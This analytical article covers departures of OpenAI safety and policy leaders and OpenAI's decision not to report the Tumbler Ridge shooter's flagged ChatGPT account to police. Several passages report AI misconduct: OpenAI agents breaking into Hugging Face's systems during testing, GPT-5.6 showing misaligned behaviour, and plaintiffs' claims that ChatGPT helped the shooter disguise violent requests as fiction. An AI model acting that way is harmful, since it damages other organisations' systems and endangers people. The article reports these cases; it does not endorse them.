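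Bonk was ready to be sceptical because executives often say they are leaving for their families, but noted that Willner had supported the claim with details. TheWrap pointed out that the post did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which was then investigating whether OpenAI's products harmed consumers. The investigation could have made a hard job harder, but nothing in the coverage connects it to his decision. He also stayed on as an adviser, which would be odd after a serious falling-out.

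### How OpenAI divided the work

Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, temporarily took direct charge of the team, and Willner agreed to advise until the end of 2023, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023). OpenAI told The Verge that it wanted "a technically-skilled lead" to design and build systems for the safe use of its technology. It was describing an engineer, whereas Willner had spent his career writing policies and running the teams that applied them.

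The press coverage does not name anyone who got the job. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work among Safety Systems, which dealt mainly with the models people were already using, the preparedness team, and Superalignment, which studied how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people.

None of the three was an obvious place for the daily work of reading flagged conversations and closing accounts. That work continued, and by 2026 OpenAI had divided Willner's duties among Product Policy, the misuse investigators, the operations staff and Safety Systems. He therefore had no single successor, and a departure from any one of these groups affects only part of his former role.

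### Product policy and the "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister was vice president of product policy, probably the post closest in subject matter to Willner's old one. She had worked at Meta and spent seven years at Palantir, a data-analysis company.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and its opening paragraphs, carried by The Currency, report that OpenAI told her she was being dismissed for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". The company praised her contributions and said that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised there, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

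In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Journal's anonymous sources said that Beiermeister had told colleagues before her dismissal that she opposed the plan. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, she also thought that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers and that its protections against child exploitation material were too weak.

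A hypothetical example illustrates Beiermeister's reported worry about teenagers. If a million of them try to get into adult mode and the age check stops 95 per cent, fifty thousand still get through. A stricter check would stop more of them, but it would also turn away more adults, the feature's intended customers. Someone in product policy has to decide how many failures are acceptable before launch, and could conclude that no available check is good enough. OpenAI's own advisory council on well-being and AI also had doubts and had asked the company to reconsider the release, TechSpot reports.

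The published facts fit either account of the dismissal. OpenAI may have dismissed Beiermeister for misconduct, or it may have used the complaint as a pretext to remove someone who opposed adult mode. The timing does little to settle the question, because a January dismissal would have fallen between the product's announcement in October and its planned release in the first quarter of 2026 whatever the cause. Beiermeister's mentorship programme for women, which she started in early 2025, is not evidence of discrimination or a pretext, though Landymore mentions it and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The useful evidence would be the complaint itself, its date and OpenAI's record of its investigation, none of which is public.

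### Safety Systems

Lilian Weng led Safety Systems until 2024, when she left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, with other OpenAI researchers. Johannes Heidecke replaced her. Unlike Willner, he had risen through the company, which he joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. His work covered model alignment, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

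Rule-based rewards are one way a trust and safety policy can become part of a model's training. Staff break the policy into short statements that are true or false of a given reply. For a message from someone thinking about suicide, these might include "the reply gives a method" and "the reply is sympathetic". A second model then checks each draft reply against the statements, and the training process turns the results into a score. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. If the statements are badly chosen, it will learn the wrong behavior just as thoroughly, so the people who write them have a good deal of influence over what hundreds of millions of users are told.

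OpenAI's model policy team, part of Safety Systems, wrote rules for the model and was responsible for how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. Its head, Andrea Vallone, told colleagues in the autumn of 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reports that the company was looking for a replacement and that Vallone's team would answer directly to Heidecke in the meantime. Beiermeister, who led the team that wrote rules for users, lost her post within days of Vallone's planned departure, so both teams had just lost their leaders at the start of 2026.

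Six months later Heidecke told staff that he was leaving too. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) describes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, about a reorganisation that preceded the departure. Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and OpenAI's safety teams would now report to her. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese, and Stan adds that OpenAI was looking for a permanent head. The coverage does not include an explanation from Heidecke.

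Chen explained the merger by writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Zeff that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. IT之家's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in Business Insider, says an OpenAI spokesperson argued that safety staff need to understand what a model can do and that researchers need to understand what harm it might cause.

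### The only ethicist

Chloé Bakalar, previously chief ethicist at Meta, joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025. She left in July 2026 without a public announcement, and the Financial Times first reported her departure a month later in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. At OpenAI she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, on how people interact with AI, and on the debate about whether machines could be conscious. This work differs from trust and safety tasks such as closing fraudulent accounts, although the work on how people interact with AI overlaps with a model policy team's decisions about distressed or lonely users.

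A person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that Bakalar had been the only dedicated ethicist at the company and that nobody had replaced her. OpenAI answered that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams handled it. Bakalar declined to comment, but she had recently told a conference that no one person should serve as "the moral centre of an AI developer".

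She and the company may have meant different things. If ethics is everyone's responsibility and one person also has time to work on it, that person can notice when everyone else has been too busy. Without such a person, making ethics everyone's responsibility is hard to distinguish from having no arrangement at all. However, one ethicist was already very few for a company valued at $852 billion, so it would be a mistake to put much weight on the loss.

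### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the safety team's work on transparency, left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling catastrophic risks, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. He wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees.

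Robinson explained his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Under this approach, which the company calls iterative deployment, it releases a model, looks for problems, and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

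This is also how trust and safety teams have always worked. They write a rule, somebody finds a way around it, and they rewrite the rule. The method is reasonable when each failure is small and repairable, for example by refunding a scam victim and closing the scammer's account, but much less so when one failure could be very large. Robinson's example was a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He asked readers to imagine similar agents locking hospitals' computer systems as a ransomware gang would, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

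Robinson proposed that AI companies adopt the layers of backup that nuclear power plants and busy airports use to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He thought that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do." Robinson partly concedes a weakness in this comparison. Engineers understand how a reactor fails and can run the same design for decades, whereas OpenAI replaces its models every few months and is still learning what they do. He called for a new science of controlling AI agents, which suggests that other people don't entirely know how either. But an AI company can plan slowly and have a second team check the first team's work before that science is complete.

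OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That same week it had cancelled the launch of one of its Astra models because the model failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation is evidence that the tests were not only for show, but it does less to answer Robinson's complaint that the company finds its problems late and in a hurry.

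Some readers were unimpressed for another reason. One wrote on X that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much of its stock they hold and have sold. The request is fair, because money makes it easier to resign and speak, and people without it may stay quiet, so the public hears from an unrepresentative group. But a person's stock holdings have no bearing on whether trial and error is a safe way to release autonomous agents.

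OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers shortly before the essay appeared, for what it called improper handling of sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, said the company had disclosed too little, because everything depended on what the information was. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's exit.

### Posts, tenures and successors

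The table covers trust and safety, as Willner defines it, and the most closely related roles. Where a start date is uncertain, the table gives the range that the published dates allow.

| Post | Holder | Months served | Stated reason for leaving | Successor or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of trust and safety | Dave Willner | 17 (February 2022 to July 2023) | Young children and an intense job; wish to help smaller companies | Mira Murati as interim; OpenAI then divided the work |
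| Head of Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Under 24 (2023 to 2024) | Co-founding Thinking Machines Lab | Johannes Heidecke |
| Head of model policy | Andrea Vallone | Start date unclear; left at the end of 2025 | None reported | Heidecke took direct charge during a search |
| Vice president of product policy | Ryan Beiermeister | Start date unclear; at OpenAI by early 2025, dismissed January 2026 | OpenAI: sexual discrimination, which Beiermeister denies | None named in the coverage |
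| Head of Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | About 24 (2024 to July 2026) | None reported | Saachi Jain as interim |
| AI ethics lead | Chloé Bakalar | 11 (August 2025 to July 2026) | None; declined to comment | None |
| Lead on safety transparency | David Robinson | About 42 at the company | Too little care; a "broken" culture | None named in the coverage |
| Interim head of Safety Systems | Saachi Jain | Took over in July 2026 | | |
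| Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | Took over in July 2026 | | |

Robinson's post is only partly relevant here. His launch reports described how models handle both ordinary misuse and catastrophic risks, but the Preparedness Framework covers only catastrophic risks.

Press lists of OpenAI's safety leaders are much broader. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to being the drummer in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, and named five people: Jan Leike, Miles Brundage, Vallone, Achiam and Heidecke. Leike led Superalignment. Brundage led work on "AGI readiness", or how prepared the world is for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Achiam had led a team called Mission Alignment before he became chief futurist. Of the five, only Vallone and Heidecke were responsible for how the current product responds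 to users who want something harmful. The list omits Willner, Beiermeister and Bakalar.

Leike resigned in May 2024 over long-standing disagreements with the leadership and said that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) described further exits among AGI safety researchers that summer, and quoted OpenAI's reply that it was proud of its safety record. Aleksander Mądry was head of preparedness until OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness in 2026, and Engadget noted that this person still held the post when Heidecke left.

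The two kinds of departure would do different damage. When Superalignment's leaders left and OpenAI closed the team, the company lost research on systems that did not yet exist, and ChatGPT's users would have noticed no immediate change. If the head of product policy leaves during a dispute over teenagers and erotica, the effect could reach users within weeks.

### Why they left

Reporters' first explanation for these departures is usually conflict with product goals. Robinson plainly gave this reason, and so did Leike, though he worked on alignment. Chen's memo partly supports it. He agreed with Robinson that models were coming faster and that safety work had become harder to coordinate, but they disagreed about whether the company was coping. Willner didn't complain of any such conflict, Weng left to start a company, and Heidecke and Bakalar gave no public reason. Beiermeister's case is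 in dispute. Only one of the seven departures in the table is a clear example of conflict with product goals.

Burnout describes Willner's case best, in the ordinary sense that the job took more time than he had. He didn't describe distress at the material, or the damage to conscience that Skeadas and colleagues call moral injury. Safety staff were not the only people at OpenAI with intense jobs. Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that two senior commercial executives, Fidji Simo and Kate Rouch, left their posts for health reasons.

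Her article is more useful as evidence of ordinary executive turnover. Simo, Rouch, the finance chief Sarah Friar and the revenue chief Denise Dresser all joined in a hiring spree that began about two years earlier, and by August 2026 only Friar was still in her original role. Dresser had lasted less than a year. Fortune (2026) also reports that the leader of the Sora video app, the vice president for science and a chief technology officer for business products all announced their departures in April. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June, five months after returning to the company. Willner's seventeen months and Heidecke's two years look unremarkable by comparison.

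A rough calculation points the same way. If a company has a steady number of posts, the average tenure is the number of posts multiplied by the period, divided by the number of exits. The IT之家 article lists eight leaders who left OpenAI's safety teams in the 26 months before it appeared, starting in May 2024. The average tenure was about 32 months if there were ten such posts, and about 16 if there were five. For the four commercial executives, three exits in at most 24 months give an average of 32 months or less. So safety leaders may have left at about the same rate as commercial ones, or twice as fast, depending on how many safety posts there were. OpenAI has never published that number, and press lists count only the people who leave.

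Turnover at this rate could still be harmful, because much of what a policy chief knows is why the team decided hard cases as it did, and those reasons are often not written down. A new sales chief, by contrast, can look up last year's revenue.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* gives a less flattering explanation for the summer's departures. One anonymous source called them a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership" as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The article counts the heads of safety and ethics and the chief futurist among those who left. But it is mostly about the commercial side, where co-founder Greg Brockman was building a new team, and the source did not single out anyone in safety.

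How OpenAI handled the vacancies is better evidence than the source's opinion. It announced Dresser's successor along with her exit, as one would expect if it wanted the same job done better. It put an interim head in Heidecke's place and did not replace Bakalar. Good candidates may have been hard to find, but if OpenAI thought the people in these jobs were the problem, it showed less urgency about finding better ones in safety than in sales.

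The merger of research and safety explains Heidecke's exit better than it explains any other. It happened before he left and placed his teams under Glaese, and people who run a department often leave when someone else takes charge of it. There is a good case for the merger, because much of the enforcement at an AI developer happens in training. Safety staff who are involved months before launch can change what the model learns, while those who first see it shortly before launch can only add a filter, delay the release or accept the problem.

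The objection to this arrangement is that a safety lead who wants to delay a launch must now persuade people who are also responsible for meeting the schedule. aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* emphasises that Glaese reports to Chen, whose main job is to produce better models. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, so the company had at least some experience of this. Whether the arrangement is good depends on how Glaese settles disagreements over launches, which outsiders rarely hear about.

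Gizmodo's charitable explanation was that a young industry is still working out where safety checks should go. It conceded that there was no direct evidence for the harsher explanation, that OpenAI was cutting checks to release products faster. That assessment is right about Heidecke, but no single explanation fits all the departures. Ordinary turnover probably accounts for more of them than the headlines suggest. It explains Robinson's resignation least well, because he had stayed so long and gave such specific reasons.

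### Before and after two departures

Motives are hard to establish, but if a departure damaged a team, the team's output should show it. Outsiders can see some of this output, and most of it is dated: revisions of the usage policies, reports on abuse the company has stopped, safety reports published with new models, and job vacancies. Comparing what appeared in the year or so before the person left with what appeared afterwards can show whether anything stopped, slowed down or changed in kind.

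It is easy to get this comparison wrong. Policies published in the first few months after a leader departs may be partly that leader's work. A growing company publishes more of everything, which can hide a decline in one team. A rise in reported abuse might mean better detection, more abuse, or a decision to publicise cases that the company used to handle quietly. Some of the most important decisions never appear in the published output, such as whether to tell the police about a single account. OpenAI had to make that decision in a case later linked to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

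Willner's departure is the easier of the two to examine because more time has passed. While he was in charge, OpenAI stopped registering developers' applications, and in February 2023 it combined its separate rules on content and on types of application into one set of usage policies. It published no regular reports on abuse during that time. In January 2024, six months after he left, the company rewrote the usage policies and removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, but kept a ban on developing weapons. In February, working with Microsoft, it published a report on accounts it had closed because they belonged to hacking groups linked to foreign governments. It published a report on covert influence campaigns in May.

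OpenAI's visible trust and safety work increased after the head of the team left without a named successor. This is decent evidence that the function survived, but it doesn't show that the company was better off without him. By 2024 OpenAI had far more users and an American presidential election was approaching, so it had strong reasons to publish reports on foreign interference whoever was in charge. The effect of his departure on the rewritten policy is harder to judge, because a head of trust and safety might have resisted dropping the military ban or might have written the new text himself. The only sign of a loss is that, with the post vacant, the chief technology officer had to run the team on top of her other work.

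The timing of Heidecke's exit makes its effect on safety hard to judge. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same week that the news came out, and said that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. A few weeks later, the company confirmed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI had trained those agents and set up the tests while Heidecke was still head of Safety Systems, so if the incident reflects on anyone's leadership, it reflects at least partly on his. Simply comparing July with August would therefore give the misleading impression that safety got worse after he left.

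After that, OpenAI became more cautious in public. In August it slowed the development of Astra to strengthen its internal security. By early October it had cancelled a launch after failed safety tests and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International. The break-in is an obvious cause. It had alarmed governments, and the United States had begun to restrict the release of powerful models, so almost any leadership would have slowed down. One could also credit Glaese and Jain, though their role is less obvious, and the merger's supporters might say that this was the earlier influence on launch decisions that Chen had promised. The company made these decisions while its safety organisation had an interim head, so having a temporary leader did not prevent it from stopping a launch.

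Robinson's departure may eventually allow a cleaner comparison than either of these. He oversaw 12 launch reports of broadly the same kind, and OpenAI will presumably keep publishing them. Readers could check whether later reports cover the same risks, disclose as many unfavourable results, and come out on launch day or later. A shorter report would not prove much, but if a category of test appeared in all 12 reports and was then dropped, it would be worth asking why.

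## One flagged account at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been describing gun violence to the chatbot. Some staff wanted to tell the police, but the company decided against it. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Leaks and lawsuits have since made OpenAI's decision one of the best documented in the field, although the two sides still dispute who made it and why.

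### The decision in June 2025

An automated system flagged the account. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that human reviewers then assessed whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the company should refer her to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. The company's rule allowed a referral only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

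The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported details that OpenAI had not volunteered. According to its anonymous sources, Van Rootselaar had described the violent scenarios over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders declined. OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that it had considered a referral and concluded that the case did not meet its criteria.

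Accounts differ on how worried those employees were. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says they saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which would have met the rule almost word for word. The Journal says only that they saw a sign of "potential real-world violence". If the Journal is right, an employee could have agreed that the case fell short of the rule and still have wanted to call the police. The leaders would then have refused to make an exception, rather than overruled a finding that the danger was imminent.

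O'Leary's description of a later change suggests that reviewers had been looking for a target, a means and a time. Someone who writes one violent scene after another without naming a school or a date would probably not meet those criteria, and neither would a crime novelist, whom the rule ought to protect.

After the ban, she opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not catch it. The company discovered the account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had named her. OpenAI had banned her without a referral, so she knew the company had noticed her, but nobody who could visit her home knew about it.

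### The shooting and the looser rule

Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant. About 25 other people were injured. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*).

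The Journal's story appeared about ten days after the shooting, and Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives. The justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In her February 26 letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence might never mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. She added that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

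OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible" risk but has changed what it accepts as evidence of one. Reviewers applying the same wording could therefore reach opposite decisions before and after the change.

O'Leary dated the change to "several months ago", and Global News asked exactly when. The date matters because a looser rule doesn't affect closed cases unless somebody reopens them. If OpenAI changed the rule in the autumn of 2025, it had some months in which it could have reviewed the June file again and possibly made a call. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked the company to review a year of flagged cases. The Logic reports that, according to Solomon, Altman said the reassessments were already under way.

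Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated April 23, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The Next Web pointed out that Altman had not mentioned the employees who wanted to report the account. It also noted that OpenAI could reverse its new rule at any time, because no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats.

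### The lawsuits

One of the wounded, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, survived with a severe brain injury, and her mother sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. In April the families of seven victims, including Maya's, sued OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own suits on September 2 (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Eby said these suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

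The province itself sued OpenAI on September 21. It wants the company to pay for the recovery, including rebuilding the school. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The September plaintiffs made a new claim about who decided not to tell the RCMP. They say the Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended reporting it, but the global affairs team overruled them. Global affairs, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, handles public relations and dealings with governments. The plaintiffs say Lehane or someone under him made the decision and Altman ratified it. They make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

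Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved or that the investigators reported to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. In December one plaintiff, whose wife was the educational assistant, also alleged that the company had rejected the recommendation twice, partly because of worries about its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denied this motive and said that Altman had not been involved, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

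| | OpenAI's account | Press reports | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers saw | A policy violation, but no "credible and imminent planning" | Gun violence scenarios over several days, which worried some staff | A credible threat to real people |
| Who made the decision | Neither Lehane nor Altman | Unnamed leaders | Lehane or a subordinate, with Altman's approval |
| Why they made no referral | The case did not meet the threshold | OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against privacy and needless distress | Fear for the company's image and valuation |

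Internal emails could fairly easily confirm or disprove Kwon's denial, which is a reason to take it seriously. But Kwon told Bond who had not made the decision and did not say who had. If investigators and lawyers disagreed, the dispute would most naturally have gone to the executive above both of them, but there is no public evidence that it did.

In one of two attempts to end the litigation, OpenAI argued in September that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province disagrees and wants to sue in California because OpenAI is headquartered there.

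In a motion that became public in December, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. California courts have held since the 1970s that a psychotherapist must take steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI says it has no such duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the danger, while a chatbot company has text from hundreds of millions of strangers. The comparison fits this account better than most, because people at OpenAI had read the conversations and discussed what she might do. But the therapist's duty usually depends on an identifiable victim, and OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of her messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. The company makes the same argument about its duty to warn in a case over a 2025 shooting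 at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The court has scheduled a hearing on the motion for February 11, 2027, and has not ruled on liability. On December 3 the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

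Much of the dispute over the chats is about ChatGPT's behaviour and has little bearing on the June decision. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested that she seek professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT taught her to disguise violent requests as fiction, and that it last messaged her on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". Both accounts could be true, since a model may refuse one request and answer the next. But the plaintiffs place these exchanges after the ban, so the June reviewers could not have read them.

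The coverage does not break down the refusals by account. If a large share came from her second account, ChatGPT was refusing her requests while nobody at OpenAI knew she was back.

### Strict and loose thresholds in numbers

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company made 126,597 reports to the child-protection clearinghouse NCMEC in the first half of 2026 and received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. In the previous six months, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. These figures do not include referrals to the police.

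The best figure for violence referrals comes from a later Journal investigation, Wells's *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*. OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' summary of the investigation, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. This is far below the child-safety total, but American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find, and a known image is easier to recognise than violent intent.

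Neither figure measures how many dangerous people the company misses, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose reviewers look closely at 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those accounts belong to people who will attempt a serious attack. Under a strict rule, the company would report four of the ten and one in 500 of the harmless users. Under a loose rule, it would report eight of the ten and one in 20 of the harmless users.

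| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users reported | 4 | 8 |
| Dangerous users missed | 6 | 2 |
| Harmless users reported | about 20 | about 500 |
| Share of reports that are right | 1 in 6 | about 1 in 64 |

The strict rule produces 24 reports, which is within the range the Journal gave. Even under this rule, five out of six reports are about harmless people, because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one. Switching to the loose rule identifies four more dangerous people but sends the police to 480 more harmless ones, or 120 for each additional dangerous person.

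A report prevents an attack only if the police can act on it. If they stop one in four of the attacks they hear about, the loose rule prevents one more attack a year but produces 480 mistaken reports. Many people would accept that after Tumbler Ridge. They might hesitate if only one of the 10,000 users was dangerous, because there would then be 4,800 mistaken reports for each additional attack prevented.

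OpenAI would have trouble producing its own version of this table. It would learn of a missed threat only if an attack followed, and a correct report can look like a mistake. If the police visit a man who has written about shooting his colleagues and he never does it, nobody can tell whether the visit stopped him or he was never going to act.

### The case for each threshold

Users were already angry that OpenAI contacted the police at all. In August 2025, two months after the ban, the company explained in a blog post that human reviewers might refer users who planned to harm others. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the reaction. OpenAI defended its strict rule by saying that needless police involvement can distress individuals and their families. This understates the risk, since a visit from armed officers to somebody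 in a mental health crisis can end very badly.

A loose reporting rule might also reduce safety in some ways. People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before anyone else, and ChatGPT can encourage them to get help. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop sharing those thoughts. OpenAI also operates in many countries, and some police forces would use a report about a user's private conversations for purposes other than preventing a shooting.

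The law professor Michael Geist (2026) therefore argued that regulation should start with disclosure. Companies would have to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make to police each year. If the standards proved too strict, the government could write uniform ones.

Supporters of a looser reporting rule can reply that failing to report a real threat is much worse than causing an unnecessary police visit, which most people recover from. The families in Tumbler Ridge will not recover from the shooting. The company may also be the only one able to make the report.

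Local police had already been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know this history when they reviewed what she had written, which the police had not seen. Judging whether she posed a credible threat required both kinds of information, which is a further argument against requiring the company to establish such a threat by itself. A referral might still have changed nothing, since the police knew a good deal about her and the attack happened anyway.

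*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on online harms. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats. A legal duty would at least end the suspicion that companies decide these cases based on public relations. It could also produce far too many reports if companies faced a penalty for each missed threat but none for false alarms.

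A company can also loosen its rule more selectively than the table suggests. Most of the 480 extra mistakes would probably be cases that no experienced investigator found alarming. If OpenAI referred every case its investigators recommended, unless a senior colleague blocked the referral and gave a reason in writing, it would make more reports than before but perhaps far fewer than 500. If the plaintiffs' account is right, those reports would have included the June case.

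### Who has the final say

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the process now works. Reviewers escalate the most serious cases for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and help from behavioural experts. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. The document does not specify who makes the final decision when the people involved disagree.

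In February 2026 the company told the Journal that its human reviewers could refer users to the police. Yet in the June case, by the Journal's account, staff had to persuade the company's leaders to make a referral and failed. Either the reviewers had authority only in clear cases, or they lost it once a case became contentious. An analyst in that position has responsibility but not the final say, a situation that staff at other companies also describe in interviews.

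Lawyers appear to have a lot of influence. Inshorts' summary of the later Journal investigation describes a meeting at which staff pushed for more referrals and the legal team argued for users' privacy. A referral discloses private data, and somebody should speak for the absent user. But lawyers also protect the company, and colleagues may find it hard to tell whether they are defending the user's interests or the company's.

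The Next Web reports that OpenAI kept the conversations, but little else is public about its records. A useful file would also contain the investigators' recommendation, who rejected it and which part of the rule the case did not meet. Once the company dropped the requirement for a named target, staff could use such files to find every case that had been rejected for lacking one. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for these files first, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep them short.

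The decision can stay with the people involved for a long time. Kwon told Bond that these employees know they may make a decision "that they'll think about for the rest of their lives". Kwon was defending the company against a lawsuit at the time, but the remark is consistent with what trust and safety staff have told researchers. An employee who urged the leaders to call the police, and then learned of the shooting from the news, would closely fit the description of moral injury. Someone who honestly applied the threshold and closed the file may struggle just as much. None of the dozen has given a named account in the coverage, so outsiders can't tell how they are or how many still work at OpenAI.

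### Whether staffing or turnover mattered

There is little evidence that staffing affected the June decision. An overstretched team typically misses a case or closes it after a few seconds. In this case, the automated system flagged the account, reviewers read the conversations, and about a dozen people argued about them.

Most of the leadership changes at OpenAI came too late to explain the decision not to refer the account. Johannes Heidecke was running Safety Systems in June 2025 and stayed for another year, and Andrea Vallone and Ryan Beiermeister had not yet left. Dave Willner had left two years earlier, and no one person had replaced him. An influential head of trust and safety might have won the argument for a referral, or might have agreed with the lawyers. There is no evidence in the published record that either outcome was more likely.

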